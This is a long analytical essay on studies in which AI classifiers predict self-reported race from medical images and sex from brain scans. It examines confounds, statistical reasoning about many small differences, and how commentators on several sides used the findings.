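| Chest X-ray | 208,991 in three collections | 0.98 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
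| Chest CT scan | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-ray | 997 | 0.91 | none |
| Hand X-ray | 691 | 0.87 or 0.91 | none |
| Mammogram | 27,160 | 0.81 | none |

Gichoya and colleagues give two figures for the hand X-rays, 0.87 in one table and 0.91 in another. Their abstract lists the mammogram figure among the outside tests, although all the mammograms came from Emory. The chest X-rays are the strongest evidence, because a model trained in any one of Boston, Stanford or Atlanta also worked in the other two. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 with chest X-rays of 1,296 patients. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the way the earlier team reused a partly trained network may have lowered that score.

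Even with an AUC of 0.98, a model can wrongly assign many patients to a group when that group is small. If the scores for Black patients and for everyone else follow bell curves of equal width, one cut-off classifies about 93 per cent of each group correctly. In the Stanford collection, about 7 per cent of the patients labelled Black, white or Asian were Black, so slightly more than half of those flagged as Black at that cut-off would be white or Asian.

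### What the classifiers did not need

The researchers first considered known average differences between the groups as possible explanations, and tested how well each one predicted race without the image. A model given only a patient's body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height) had an AUC of 0.55. Diagnoses alone gave 0.61 at most. Breast density gave 0.54, or 0.61 with the patient's age added, and the abstract gives the second figure as the one for breast density. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65.

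The image classifiers also performed about as well when the researchers controlled for some of these factors. Among patients of similar body mass, the AUC was between 0.92 and 0.99. Among patients whose X-rays showed no disease, it was 0.95 for Black patients, as high as for the whole collection. When the researchers dimmed the brightest parts of the X-rays to hide differences in bone density, the AUC was still about 0.95.

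None of these differences is enough to explain the result alone. In the abstract, Gichoya and colleagues went further, writing that the detection is "not due to proxies", which the tests can't establish. For example, two people with the same BMI can carry their fat in different places, which an X-ray may show. In the discussion, they accept that a combination of these and other features could be partly responsible. One of their experiments also deserves more attention than they gave it. When they trained a model on data in which the diseases were equally distributed, its AUC was 0.75, far below 0.98, though the smaller training set may account for some of the fall.

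They then damaged the images to find out where the information was. One filter removed fine texture and kept only broad areas of light and dark, and the model did well until the picture was badly blurred. Another filter kept only the texture, and the model still performed well on pictures so degraded that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. Shrinking the image to a grid of four pixels by four left the score above chance, and cutting out any one ninth of the film made almost no difference. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), the same team's preprint, also reported the reverse test, in which a model given only one ninth of the film scored 0.87 or 0.88 with any part of the top row, but 0.60 with the middle of the bottom row.

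The signal for race is present throughout the image and survives almost any damage to it. Equipment can produce a signal with the same properties, as clues to the hospital did in the pneumonia study, because a machine's settings affect the whole image at once. These properties therefore don't show that the signal comes from something deep in the body.

### A warning about unequal care

Before reporting any results, Gichoya and colleagues defined race as a "social, political, and legal construct" that combines how other people see someone with how that person identifies. They wrote that the ability to predict race was not itself the important issue. They worried that a model for diagnosing disease could incidentally learn to detect race and make more mistakes for one group. A radiologist checking the model's work could not see race in the image, and so might never notice the pattern.

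The researchers who tested whether models could recognise race from medical images wanted to explain an earlier finding. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, had found that diagnostic models wrongly classified Black patients as healthy more often than white patients. The models were given only the images, so an ability to recognise race might explain how they came to treat the groups differently.

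This explanation holds only if the image contains information about race, a model trained to find disease picks it up, and the model uses it in its diagnoses. The published article establishes the first condition. For the second, Banerjee and colleagues trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and used its internal numbers to predict race, with an AUC of 0.86 for Black patients. That experiment is missing from the main table of the published article, and the team did not test the third condition. Yet they wrote in their discussion that AI models "appear to make use of this capability" to produce different health outcomes, just after acknowledging that they had found no new disparities.

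Other researchers have since looked at the second and third conditions. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) summarises work by Glocker and colleagues, who found that race was about as easy to predict from the internal numbers of a single-disease X-ray model as from those of a network trained only on everyday photographs, so training on disease had added little or no information about race. Glocker and colleagues also found that the gaps in underdiagnosis tended to disappear once they accounted for age, sex and how common each disease was in each group. The warning was reasonable, but the harm it describes is still mostly hypothetical.

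### Ten months as a preprint

According to Emory University, the preprint "sparked a firestorm". Some people doubted that the researchers had really checked for other explanations, and some were outraged that they had released the paper. Gichoya recalled that some editors asked how the team dared to publish it without peer review. She answered that the findings were so troubling that others needed to be able to work on them. The team also released its code, hoping somebody would spot what it had missed.

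The editors had a good reason to object, because a preprint about race was bound to reach readers who would never see the corrected version. Simonite (2021), in *These Algorithms Look at X-Rays—and Somehow Detect Your Race*, covered it for Wired within weeks. The radiology journalist Ridley, in *Artificial Intelligence Insider*, asked readers whether radiology AI was racist, though he did mention that the study still had to go through peer review. Vice and Quillette joined in. In December 2021, five months before the reviewed article appeared, Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, issued a policy brief on the findings. (A later section looks at who shares preprints.)

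How much damage this did depends on what changed between the preprint and the final version. According to *Potential for Racial Bias in AI Algorithms for Radiology*, a trade report on the final version, the reviewers required more experiments and the conclusion stayed the same. The AUCs for Black patients on chest X-rays changed by less than 0.02. The figure for mammograms fell from 0.91 to 0.81, although another table in the preprint had given it as 0.84. The wording became calmer. Banerjee and colleagues had warned in the preprint that a model could "misclassify all Black patients" without radiologists noticing, but in the final version Gichoya and colleagues wrote of "race-specific errors" instead.

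On balance, releasing the paper before peer review seems defensible. Its main numbers were correct, its code was open, and the worst thing that circulated in the ten months before the reviewed version came out was an alarming hypothetical. Waiting would not have prevented the argument about the nature of race, since prominent commentators were still using the result long after the reviewed version appeared.

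### What the result says about race

In June 2023, the biologists Jerry Coyne and Luana Maroja published a long article in Skeptical Inquirer. Coyne announced it on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Our new paper in Skeptical Inquirer on the ideological subversion of biology* (2023), describing it as an account of how "progressive" ideology was harming biology. He quoted its passage on race in a later post, *An ideologically-based and misleading critique of how modern genetics is taught* (2024).

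Coyne and Maroja's main evidence is a comparison of DNA from more than 3,600 people who called themselves African American, white, East Asian or Hispanic. The DNA fell into clusters that matched people's own descriptions 99.84 per cent of the time. Coyne and Maroja concluded that even the "old and outmoded view of race" has some biological meaning. They added that physical traits can also be used to identify race, since AI programs "predict self-reported race quite accurately" from chest X-rays. Coyne asks how anyone could tell races apart if they were purely social inventions.

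The X-rays strengthen this case in one respect, because a prejudiced observer might imagine a difference in faces or behaviour, but nobody expected to see one in chest X-rays. Coyne's position is also milder than "race is real" suggests. He prefers to speak of populations, denies that the classical races have sharp boundaries, and insists that genetic differences have no bearing on moral or legal equality.

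Less careful writers stated the conclusion more bluntly. The blog post *Oh Noes! AI are going to…* took the result to show that the claim "race is just a social construct" is inaccurate. Genetic Literacy Project's *Race, anti-racism and biology* (2024) accused researchers of inconsistency for condemning race-identifying AI as systemic racism except when it reduces health disparities. Bloggers were still sharing the story in January 2026, when Cramer (2026) quoted an old news report about it in *AI Just Signed Its Own Death Warrant*.

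On the other side, an author of a similar study of heart scans wrote in an essay for King's College London that race "is not a biological category" and that genetic variation is greater within racial groups than between them. The writer also described AI systems as absorbing and reproducing the biases built into the world. James Zou, a Stanford data scientist, called race a social construct "with no biological basis" in Stanford HAI's *Hidden Racial Variables*, an interview about the risks and benefits of such predictions.

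The best version of this view accepts that the scans differ but denies that "race" is a good name for the difference. The categories vary between countries and periods while people's bodies stay the same. The anthropologist Alan Goodman said in Biometric Update's *Researchers question how AI system can determine race from X-rays*, "You call this race. I call this geographical variation." He admitted that he did not know how a system could find geography in an X-ray. Elaine Guevara, the Duke University anthropologist whom Coyne was criticising, argues that racism also changes people's bodies by affecting their food, housing, safety and medical care. A scan could then reveal someone's race because of how society has treated people of that race.

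Models can also predict race without medical images. MIT News' *Artificial intelligence predicts patients' race from medical images* mentions a related study in which models identified patients' race from doctors' notes after the researchers had removed explicit references to it. The notes may still describe bodies and illnesses, but they also reflect who wrote them, where, and for what kind of visit.

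### Many small differences

Both sides cite true facts about variation that appear to contradict each other. In 1972, the geneticist Richard Lewontin found that 85 per cent of human genetic variation lies within populations and only about 6 per cent between the classical races. Critics of the biological reading often rely on this result. But in 2003 A. W. F. Edwards pointed out that small differences in many genes can together identify a person's group, even when each one is almost useless on its own.

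A simple model shows how. Suppose two groups differ on each of n independent features by d standard deviations, and that the features follow bell curves. Adding the features together gives

AUC = Φ(d√n / √2),

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. If d is 0.1, more than 99 per cent of the variation in any one feature is within the groups, and that feature gives an AUC of 0.53. A thousand such features give 0.99.

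Many small differences in genes or pixels can together distinguish two groups reliably, although real cases need more of them because the differences are correlated with one another. Lewontin's figures therefore don't show that races are impossible to tell apart. An AUC of 0.98 also doesn't show that Black and white patients' chests are very different, or different in any way that matters to a doctor. The score measures how reliably the differences separate the two groups when combined, and each difference may be tiny.

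The score also cannot show whether the division between the groups is natural or social in origin. People in socially defined groups often differ physically, which answers Coyne's question about how anyone could tell purely social groups apart. American law and custom defined who counts as Black largely by ancestry, so the label correlates with ancestry. "No biological basis" is therefore too strong if it means that the label has no biological correlates, but it is defensible if it means that biology did not determine the categories.

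A third group of sceptics played down the whole result. The Next Web's *No, MIT's new AI can't determine a person's race from medical images* described the model as merely guessing the labels that people had put in a database, a trick that would work with "any database with any labels". Every classifier does guess labels, but it can't do so successfully with any labels at all. If the labels had been assigned by coin toss, the model would have scored about 0.5 on unseen patients. The model could predict the actual labels at hospitals that were not in its training data, so they must correlate with something in the images.

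The signal that reveals race in these images could include inherited features, the effects of surroundings on the body, and differences in how staff take the images. Banerjee and colleagues tested the second possibility, reasoning that if a lifetime of worse conditions left the marks, race should be easier to detect in older patients. They found no such trend. The hand X-rays came from a collection made for judging children's bone age, so decades of hard work can't explain those scores either. Early childhood conditions, inheritance, or the equipment still could.

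Comparing self-reported race with DNA in the same patients would help more. If scans of people who call themselves Black varied with their share of African ancestry, even among people from similar neighbourhoods, that would support the view that the differences in the scans are inherited. Scans that varied with neighbourhood instead would support an explanation based on surroundings.

### Beds, beams and body fat

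The most mundane possible explanation, that AI recognises race partly from how X-rays are taken, has the best evidence. In 2024, William Lotter reported in *Nature Communications* that the settings used to take chest X-rays influence how well AI recognises race. Sutariya and Petersen describe view position as a major contributor. For a standard film, the patient stands and the beam passes through from back to front. When patients are too ill to stand, staff usually X-ray them in bed with the beam going from front to back, which makes the heart look larger. If patients of one race have bedside films more often, for whatever reason, a model can use the view as a clue to race.

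Gichoya and colleagues had considered this sort of explanation. They argued that the models worked across hospitals, and that everyone in Boston and Stanford went through the same process. The preprint described that process as "independent of race", and the published article added "presumably". Lotter's finding shows why that word was needed. The tests at outside hospitals rule out a quirk of one hospital as the explanation, but not a practice shared by hospitals in all three cities.

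In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray* (2023), Burns, Zaiman and colleagues, including Gichoya, tested whether a model needs anatomical shapes to predict race. They reduced each film to a count of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which discards every shape. Race was still predictable. This makes an explanation based on the shape of particular bones or organs less necessary, but it doesn't establish what the model relies on, because exposure, image processing and the amount of tissue the beam crosses all change the mix of greys.

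In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025) studied magnetic resonance scans of the hearts of 218 Black and 218 white volunteers from UK Biobank, a large health research project. They matched the two groups on age and sex, and every scan came from a single machine in Cheadle, near Manchester. A classifier identified race correctly about 96 per cent of the time in 84 people whose scans had not been used to train it.

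The researchers then blurred the heart and left the rest of the picture alone, and the classifier was still right 91 per cent of the time. When they instead cropped the picture tightly around the heart, accuracy fell to 55 per cent, close to chance. Heatmaps of the regions that mattered most were brightest on the heart in only 6 per cent of images. They were brightest on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, in 42 per cent, and on artefacts, false marks that arise during scanning, in 50 per cent. Some artefacts are faint echoes of the skin and fat, so even these may partly reflect the patient's build.

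Other details complicate the account. A model given only experts' outlines of the heart chambers, without the images, predicted race with 74 per cent accuracy. Images cropped to the heart gave 55.4 per cent, perhaps because the outlines kept their position in the frame and the cropped images did not. The Black volunteers also had a higher average BMI (28.6 against 26.9). Lee and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent when they matched people on BMI as well as age. This would mean that body fat explains nearly all of the model's ability to predict race, but the figure is identical to the one for the cropped hearts and may be a misprint.

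By chance, the white volunteers were also scanned in earlier years than the Black volunteers. Lee and colleagues found that this did not affect the program that outlines the heart, but they don't report checking the race classifier, which could have used small changes in the scanner's output over time to distinguish the groups.

The paper and the essay for King's College London give rather different impressions of this work. In the paper, "bias" means that a program works less well for one group, often because the training data contained too few of its members. In the essay, the word also suggests society's unfair beliefs. The experiment found that the two groups' scans differ, mostly outside the heart, in features such as extra fat under the skin and echoes in the image. These features are not prejudices that a machine has absorbed, but readers who confuse the two meanings of "bias" will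 think that the experiment found discrimination.

### Whether hiding race makes diagnosis fairer

If a model treats patients unequally because it recognises their race, removing that information should narrow the gap. Sutariya and Petersen tested this in 2026. They trained networks to predict 11 disease labels from chest X-rays from Boston, froze the networks' weights, and measured how well their internal representations predicted disease and race. They had taken several precautions against bias, such as using only frontal views. Race was much harder to recover than in the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, with an AUC of 0.64 compared with 0.86, though the two studies also used different racial groups.

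The table shows the results on films from Stanford, which were not in the networks' training data. The last column is the average difference between racial groups in the AUC for disease.

| Preparation of the film | AUC for race | AUC for disease | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.623 | 0.742 | 0.078 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.624 | 0.738 | 0.071 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 | 0.068 |
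| Blanked out except around the lungs | 0.566 | 0.696 | 0.079 |

Blanking out the film removed almost half of the signal about race, measured from chance, but did not narrow the gap. Adjusting the contrast left the signal unchanged and narrowed the gap nearly as much as cropping did. On new patients from Boston, cropping widened the gap slightly, from 0.033 to 0.035. Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it reduces the information about race with little harm to diagnosis. They are right about that, but they give no margin of error for the gaps, and the differences are too small and irregular to show that hiding race makes a model fairer.

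The results for heart scans are somewhat more hopeful. Puyol-Antón, Ruijsink and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, found that a program trained mostly on white people scored about 94 per cent at outlining the heart in white patients and 86 to 89 per cent in minority groups. Lee and colleagues narrowed but did not close the gap between Black and white patients by training similar programs on the cropped images, from which race was barely predictable. They regard more equal representation in the training data as necessary in any case. Similarly, Lotter reported that correcting for acquisition settings reduced underdiagnosis.

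A later study by some of the original X-ray team found that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnosis, according to Everyday AI. This fits the idea that the models use race as a shortcut, but a model that picks up more detail of every kind might show the same pattern. In MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, Haoran Zhang, one of the lead researchers, advised hospitals to train models on their own patients if they have enough data.

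None of this requires doctors to ignore race. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an Australian member of the original team, told a critic that the team wanted people to choose openly when to use race in medical decisions, rather than remove it or leave the choice to an algorithm trained on biased practice. *More Than Just a Social Construct*, a 2023 essay in Quillette, also supports taking race into account in medicine, but on the grounds that denying its biological basis is more likely to widen health disparities than to narrow them.

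Doctors already face that choice with spirometers, which measure how well the lungs work. In *Reading Race*, a London Review of Books essay prompted by the preprint, Paul Taylor explains that the software sets the expected lung capacity of Black people 10 to 15 per cent below that of white people. When a Black patient and a white patient have the same measured lung function, it can therefore appear that only the white patient needs treatment. Whether that adjustment helps or harms Black patients depends on why the average differs and on who becomes ill at a given reading. Neither can be determined from a classifier's ability to recognise race in X-rays.

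## Sex from brain scans

In February 2024, a team at Stanford University reported that a neural network could tell men's brain scans from women's more than 90 per cent of the time. Conservative American outlets cited the result as evidence against the idea that gender is a social construct. The same week, Eric Weinstein, a former mathematical physicist, said that some people have male brains in female bodies and that society should be kinder to them. Both interpretations depend on the premise that there are two kinds of brain, which neuroscientists had been debating since 2015.

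### The mosaic dispute

Joel, Berman and colleagues (2015), in *Sex beyond the genitalia*, set two conditions for speaking of "male brains" and "female brains". Men and women should overlap little on the features that differ between them, and each brain should have all of those features in their male form or all in their female form. The researchers tested both conditions on scans of more than 1,400 people.

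The first sample had 169 women and 112 men. Joel and colleagues measured the grey matter in 116 regions and kept the ten that differed most between the sexes, by 0.70 to 0.84 standard deviations. For each region, they called the range of the most extreme third of women the "female end" and that of the most extreme third of men the "male end". In 35 per cent of brains, at least one region was at the female end and another at the male end. Only 6 per cent of brains had all ten regions in the same zone, usually the one between the two ends.

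Joel and colleagues wrote in their abstract that most brains are unique "mosaics" of features. That claim requires a loose definition of "mosaic", because only between 23 and 53 per cent of brains, depending on the dataset, had features at both the male and female ends of the range. Most of the others combined intermediate features with features at one end.

The 6 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems. By definition, only a third of women are at the female end of any region, and this would be true even if the sexes did not overlap. If the regions varied independently, almost nobody would have all ten regions at one end. The 35 per cent is better evidence, since mixed brains would disappear if the differences between the sexes were large enough.

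Joel and colleagues wrote that the question mattered because people usually take sex differences in the brain as proof that humans come in two categories, and so as a justification for treating men and women differently. They set aside whether the differences come from nature or nurture, because they thought brains did not fall into two classes either way.

Lockhart (2023), in *Because the machine can discriminate*, recounts that Marco Del Giudice and his colleagues posted a nine-page rebuttal eight days after Joel's paper was published. Their classifiers, trained on Joel's own data, identified each person's sex correctly 69 to 77 per cent of the time. Within four months the journal printed a shorter version of the rebuttal, along with two more replies that used the same approach. Rosenblatt reached about 80 per cent accuracy and concluded that brains are "typically male or typically female".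 Chekroud and colleagues reached 95 per cent, or 70 per cent after controlling for confounds. They accepted that no strict dichotomy exists, but compared men and women to cats and dogs, which can be reliably told apart by looking at the whole animal but not by any single physical feature.

### How a mixed brain can be easy to classify

These results don't conflict, because small differences can add up in brain scans as they do in X-rays. Suppose that men and women differ by 0.8 standard deviations on each of several unrelated features, close to the largest differences in Joel's first sample, and that every feature follows a bell curve. If a classifier simply adds up n features, then

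share classified correctly = Φ(0.8√n / 2),

where Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given number of standard deviations. Joel's definitions of the two ends also give the share of people who have at least one feature at each end.

| Number of features | People classified correctly | People with features at both ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 0% |
| 3 | 76% | 17% |
| 10 | 90% | 66% |
| 30 | 99% | 97% |

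Both columns rise together because each new feature helps the classifier and also gives each person another way to be atypical. With 30 features, nearly everyone is a mosaic and the classifier is almost always right. Real brains are less mixed than this and harder to classify, because their regions tend to vary together.

The remaining dispute was whether the differences amount to two types of brain. In *Analysis of Human Brain Structure* (2018), Joel, Persico and colleagues accepted that a classifier can predict sex from brain structure with about 80 per cent accuracy, but they addressed this question with methods that are not trained to tell the sexes apart. Lockhart describes two of them. One was trained on women's brains and then used to test whether men's brains looked unusual by comparison. It could tell species of monkey apart by their faces, but it could not separate men's brains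 from women's. The other sorted brains into clusters without using sex, and the clusters matched sex poorly.

That is a good answer to the comparison with cats and dogs. But the sex differences may still be important, because clustering picks up whatever varies most among people, and a difference can matter to a doctor without being the main way brains vary.

A third position is that brains lie on a continuum from female to male. In *The Human Brain Is Best Described as Being on a Female/Male Continuum*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on scans from 9,620 people and used its estimated probability that a scan came from a man as the scale. People near the middle had fewer symptoms such as anxiety and depression than people at the two ends. This continuum differs from Joel's mosaic, because a person with some features more typical of women and others more typical of men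 has no natural place on a single line.

### Ninety per cent, and "refuting" the continuum

Srikanth Ryali, Vinod Menon and colleagues at Stanford used scans of brain activity instead of structure. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood flow as a proxy for nerve cell activity. The volunteers, aged 20 to 35, lay in the scanner and thought about whatever they liked. BrainFacts' *AI Targets Location Where Female and Male Brains Differ* reports that there were 775 women and 733 men, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

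The network worked directly on the changing signal from across the whole brain. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) reported in *AI uncovers significant differences between male and female brains, study reveals* that it was right 90.2 to 91.2 per cent of the time in cross-validation, where a model trained on other people scores each person's scan. Ryali and colleagues then tested the network on other groups of people without retraining it, which many of the face studies had not done. They also found that the regions contributing most to its answers were in the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves, and in the striatum and limbic network, which are involved in learning and reward.

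In their abstract, the researchers described the results as "challenging the notion of a continuum" and sex as a "biological determinant" of how the brain is organised (reproduced on a science blog by Bownds, 2024, *Deep learning models reveal sex differences in human functional brain organization*). In the body of the paper, they made the stronger claim of "refuting this continuum hypothesis".

Stanford Medicine (2024) announced the study in a release that quoted Menon calling sex "a robust determinant of human brain organization". In the same release, the investigators noted that their work does not settle whether the differences arise early in life, or whether hormones or the different social circumstances of men and women drive them. Calling sex a biological determinant sounds like a claim about origin, which the study could not support by the researchers' own account.

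An accuracy of 90 per cent can't rule out a continuum either. If the network's scores for men and women follow two bell curves of equal width, this accuracy means that the two averages are about 2.6 standard deviations apart. There would be a slight dip between the peaks, but a score halfway between the averages would still be about 85 per cent as common as the most common scores. At an accuracy of 82 per cent, the two peaks would merge into a single broad hump. Adult height is much the same. It is a continuum, yet guessing people's sex from height alone works more than four times in five.

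### The letter of 2025

In January 2025 the same journal published *Not so binary or generalizable*, a one-page letter by Lockhart, Fuentes, Gina Rippon and Lise Eliot (2025). Rippon, a neuroscientist, had criticised the study in the press. The four pointed out that the network had misclassified 18 per cent of people from outside the original sample, about the average error rate for such studies over the previous 12 years.

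So the error rate roughly doubled on new data. The letter fairly says that the high accuracy "did not generalize", but 82 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar people is still far better than guessing. That result supports the claim that sex is predictable from these scans, but not the release's statement that the model could "almost always" tell a woman's scan from a man's.

In their letter, Lockhart and colleagues are most critical of a figure in the paper that shows men and women as two separate clouds of points. They say Ryali's team plotted only the measures that differed most between the sexes in the sample, all of which the network itself had produced. The team used t-SNE, which flattens data with many dimensions into a two-dimensional map. It keeps similar cases close together but doesn't preserve distances, so a wide gap on the map need not mean a wide gap in the data. Lockhart and colleagues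 add that perfect separation is trivial with millions of parameters and about 1,500 people. A network of that size could separate two randomly chosen groups, as long as it wasn't tested on new people.

The same problem affects the large effect sizes in the abstract, where the sexes differ by more than 1.5 standard deviations in the leading brain networks. These effect sizes are based on how regions contributed to the model's answer. A model trained to give different answers for men and women will produce contributions that differ by sex, so the effect sizes can't be compared with the 0.8 or so that Joel found in the volume of a brain region.

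Lockhart and colleagues also reject the map of influential regions altogether. They argue that a phenomenon either needs a network with millions of parameters or is simple enough for scientists to learn from, "but not both". That is too strict, since a rough map can still suggest where to look. *Generalizable sex differences in functional brain organization follow the cortical hierarchy* (Luo, Hettwer and colleagues, November 2026) gave the Stanford map some independent support. The study compared connectivity directly in four datasets covering 3,355 people aged 5 to 23. Females had stronger connections within brain networks, most of all within the default mode network, and males had stronger connections between networks.

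Brain size is a more serious objection. Men's brains are larger on average, and size affects many other measurements, including how strongly the two hemispheres connect. The letter criticises Ryali and colleagues for mentioning total brain volume in their introduction but never examining it, even though earlier work on the same data had found that size also influences classifiers of brain function. A classifier can use brain size to predict sex, but if it does, its accuracy is weaker evidence that men's and women's brains are *organised* differently.

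For brain structure, the result can depend on how researchers correct for head size. Lockhart reports that Sanchis-Segura and colleagues compared several corrections, one of which lowered the average accuracy of their classifiers to 57 per cent. But *Do Sex and Gender Have Separate Identities?* (2024) describes a study of 40,028 people by Williams and colleagues, who still found structural differences after correcting for brain and body size. Size looks like a weaker explanation for differences in brain function. *Sex differences in functional cortical organization reflect differences in network topology* attributes these to how regions connect rather than to the dimensions of the cortex. The most direct test would be to retrain the Stanford network on men and women whose brains are the same size.

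### From a brain scan to the sports field

The study's best political use was against people who had denied any systematic difference between men's and women's brains. Stock (2024), a philosopher and critic of transgender activism, wrote in UnHerd that some feminist scholars had ruled out such differences before anyone had the tools to look for them. She compared them to astronomers declaring that there were no more planets just before the telescope was invented. In her view, they had treated a belief's potential harm as evidence that it was false. She also noted that Rippon had dismissed talk of differences due to "sex alone" as "neurofoolishness" in 2019, but was now saying that sex and gender shape the brain together, which hardly anyone disputes.

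Her criticism is fair to the boldest statements on that side but less fair to Joel, who had reported sex differences in 2015 and denied only that they divide brains into two kinds.

Other outlets tied the study directly to transgender politics. The Blaze's *Scientists deal another blow to gender ideology, confirming the obvious* said that no surgery could "hide the fact of one's actual sex on a brain scan". The study could not show that, because the researchers had not recorded anyone's gender identity and their network misclassified the sex of roughly one person in ten in the original sample and nearly one in five outside it. *Even Artificial Intelligence Can Tell the Difference*, published in Daily Citizen by the Christian organisation Focus on the Family, described the network as analysing "brain structures", but it had analysed brain activity.

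Fox News wrote that the study contradicted recent claims that men and women hardly differ biologically, "especially in defense of transgender athletes competing on girls' sports teams". This moves from a claim about prediction to one about policy without an argument connecting them. The activity of a resting brain has no obvious bearing on how fast somebody swims, and measurements of strength and speed are far more relevant evidence for people who want to restrict women's sport by sex.

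Neither The Blaze nor Fox News mentioned the caveat in Stanford's release, but both quoted Rippon making much the same point when she asked whether the differences were due to biology, experience or both. The Blaze introduced her as a "leftist professor" who had "scrambled to account for" the findings, and Fox News wrote that she had "downplayed" the study. Readers of both outlets therefore encountered the researchers' own caveat only as a critic's attempt to explain away the findings.

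The Institute for Family Studies' *New Brain Research Confirms That Gender Differences Are Hardwired* makes the fullest case for a biological origin. Its writer, Leonard Sax, is a family doctor who insists on equal rights and opportunities and thinks that ignorance of sex differences has turned boys against school. Sax points readers to the picture of the two clouds and says that there is "no overlap" between women and men. But the network made some mistakes, so there must have been some overlap. A note at the end of the article qualifies the title by conceding that only some gender differences are hardwired.

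Sax makes a better argument in reply to Rippon's objection that the volunteers had lived for at least 20 years in Western societies, which could have shaped their brains. Sax says other researchers have found differences in connectivity between boys and girls in the womb. If those findings hold up, society can't have caused those differences, but they may not be the same ones the Stanford network used in adults.

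That was one of the objections in *Trust the AI Scientist?*, a reply to Sax in Fairer Disputations, an online magazine that accepts that sex differences are real. The article notes that Sax combines studies of structure, function and genes as though they all measured one thing, although experience alters structure and function. It adds that if men and women move differently in the scanner, or their bodies produce different background fluctuations, a network could learn those patterns instead of anything about thought. It concludes that it is too early to use a word like "confirmed". Readers who dismissed Rippon as partisan could have found much of her case in this article, written by somebody closer to their own side.

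In 2025 Sax used the picture again in *The Brain Binary*, published in Salvo, this time ending with the Book of Genesis. Sax writes that male and female are "of God", while the categories Black, white, Asian and Hispanic are mostly man-made. Yet classifiers recognise race in chest X-rays at least as well as the Stanford network recognises sex in brain scans. If a high score were enough to show that a category is natural, race would be natural too, which Sax does not believe.

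### Transgender people's brains

Some people on the other side of the gender debate also like the idea of two kinds of brain. They reason that if a trans woman has a female brain, her identity has a physical basis, and nobody can fairly call it a whim or a delusion. The claim that gay people are born that way follows the same reasoning. Weinstein's remark about male brains in female bodies is a simple version of this argument.

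Scientists have looked for a basis for trans identity in the brain for years. *After the trans brain* (2024), a critique of this research, describes two theories. One is that small structures in and around the hypothalamus, which are said to differ by sex, show the reverse of the usual pattern in trans people. Under the other, which covers a wider set of regions, a trans person's brain might resemble those of people of the same birth sex, those of people with the same gender identity, some combination of the two, or neither.

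Researchers can use classifiers to test whether transgender people's brains differ physically from those of other people born the same sex. They train a classifier to predict sex from the brain scans of people who are not transgender, then apply it to people who are. Lockhart found three papers up to early 2021 that tested whether a classifier could detect transgender identity in brain scans. If trans women's scans scored as more female, on average, than those of other people born male, that would be evidence of a physical difference. But the difference could still come from hormone treatment, sexual orientation or experience rather than anything present at birth.

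A difference in averages would also reveal little about any one person. Suppose that five in every 1,000 people born male are trans women, and that a classifier with 90 per cent accuracy labels all five as female. It would also label about 100 of the other 995 as female. Only about one in 20 of the people with a "female brain in a male body" would therefore be a trans woman, and the rest would be men with no doubts about being men. Beautiful Minds' *Researchers are able to classify male and female brains with >90% accuracy*, a favourable newsletter article on the Stanford study, listed the lack of data on gender identity among the study's limits and expressed hope that somebody would run the comparison.

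Stock rejects the idea on other grounds, arguing that a "male brain" is only an average over many men, with plenty of exceptions, and that it makes no sense to separate this average from men's bodies and assign it to women who resemble it. Her objection fits the statistics well, but it also counts against reading the Stanford result as the discovery of a male brain and a female brain.

*After the trans brain* argues that the concept of a trans brain depends on the brain having two sexed forms, so Joel's mosaic undermines it. When The Blaze celebrated two forms, it was defending a premise that its opponents could use. One researcher interviewed for *Epistemic Injustice in Brain Studies of (Trans)Gender Identity* (2021) took both sides, rejecting the mosaic because "it's not what I've seen" and agreeing in the next sentence that only the reproductive system comes in two distinct forms.

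None of this determines how the law should treat trans people. Someone can support their rights without believing in a trans brain, or accept that such a brain exists and still want entry to women's prisons or sports to depend on birth sex.

### Differences that do not line up

*Robust but independent sex differences in human brain function, structure, and behavior* (Liu, Mahony and colleagues, 2026) used data on 978 volunteers, 455 men and 523 women, from the Human Connectome Project, which had also supplied the training scans for Ryali's team. Each volunteer had completed seven tasks in the scanner, including gambling, listening to language and moving parts of the body. The data also included measurements of brain volume and of 86 traits and abilities, from anxiety to grip strength.

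The researchers found sex differences in activation across about 85 per cent of the cortex. Most appeared in only some tasks, and they were small to moderate, typically about 0.3 standard deviations. When the researchers split the sample in half at random, the two halves gave similar maps. They then trained classifiers to predict sex from each kind of data.

| Data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Activation specific to particular tasks | 88% |
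| Activation common to all tasks | 62% |
| Volume of brain regions | 86% |
| The same, after removing total grey matter volume | 65% |
| Behaviour and abilities | 91% |
| The same, without grip strength | 76% |

The two adjusted rows are the most useful. Much of what a classifier learns from brain structure is brain size, as the critics of Ryali's team had said. Grip strength accounts for a good part of the score for behaviour, since the sexes differ in it more than in anything else the researchers measured. That result is more useful in debates about sport than a resting-state brain scan.

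Liu and colleagues also asked whether people who are typical of their sex in one respect are typical in others. They gave each person three scores, for how confidently a classifier recognised their sex from brain activation, from relative brain volume and from behaviour. The correlations between these scores were all below 0.07. A woman whose brain activity was very typical of women was no more likely than other women to have typically female brain structure or behaviour. Armin Raznahan, who led the research, told The Transmitter that the differences are "really uncoupled" (*Brain's sex differences are subtle and contradictory, large MRI study finds*).

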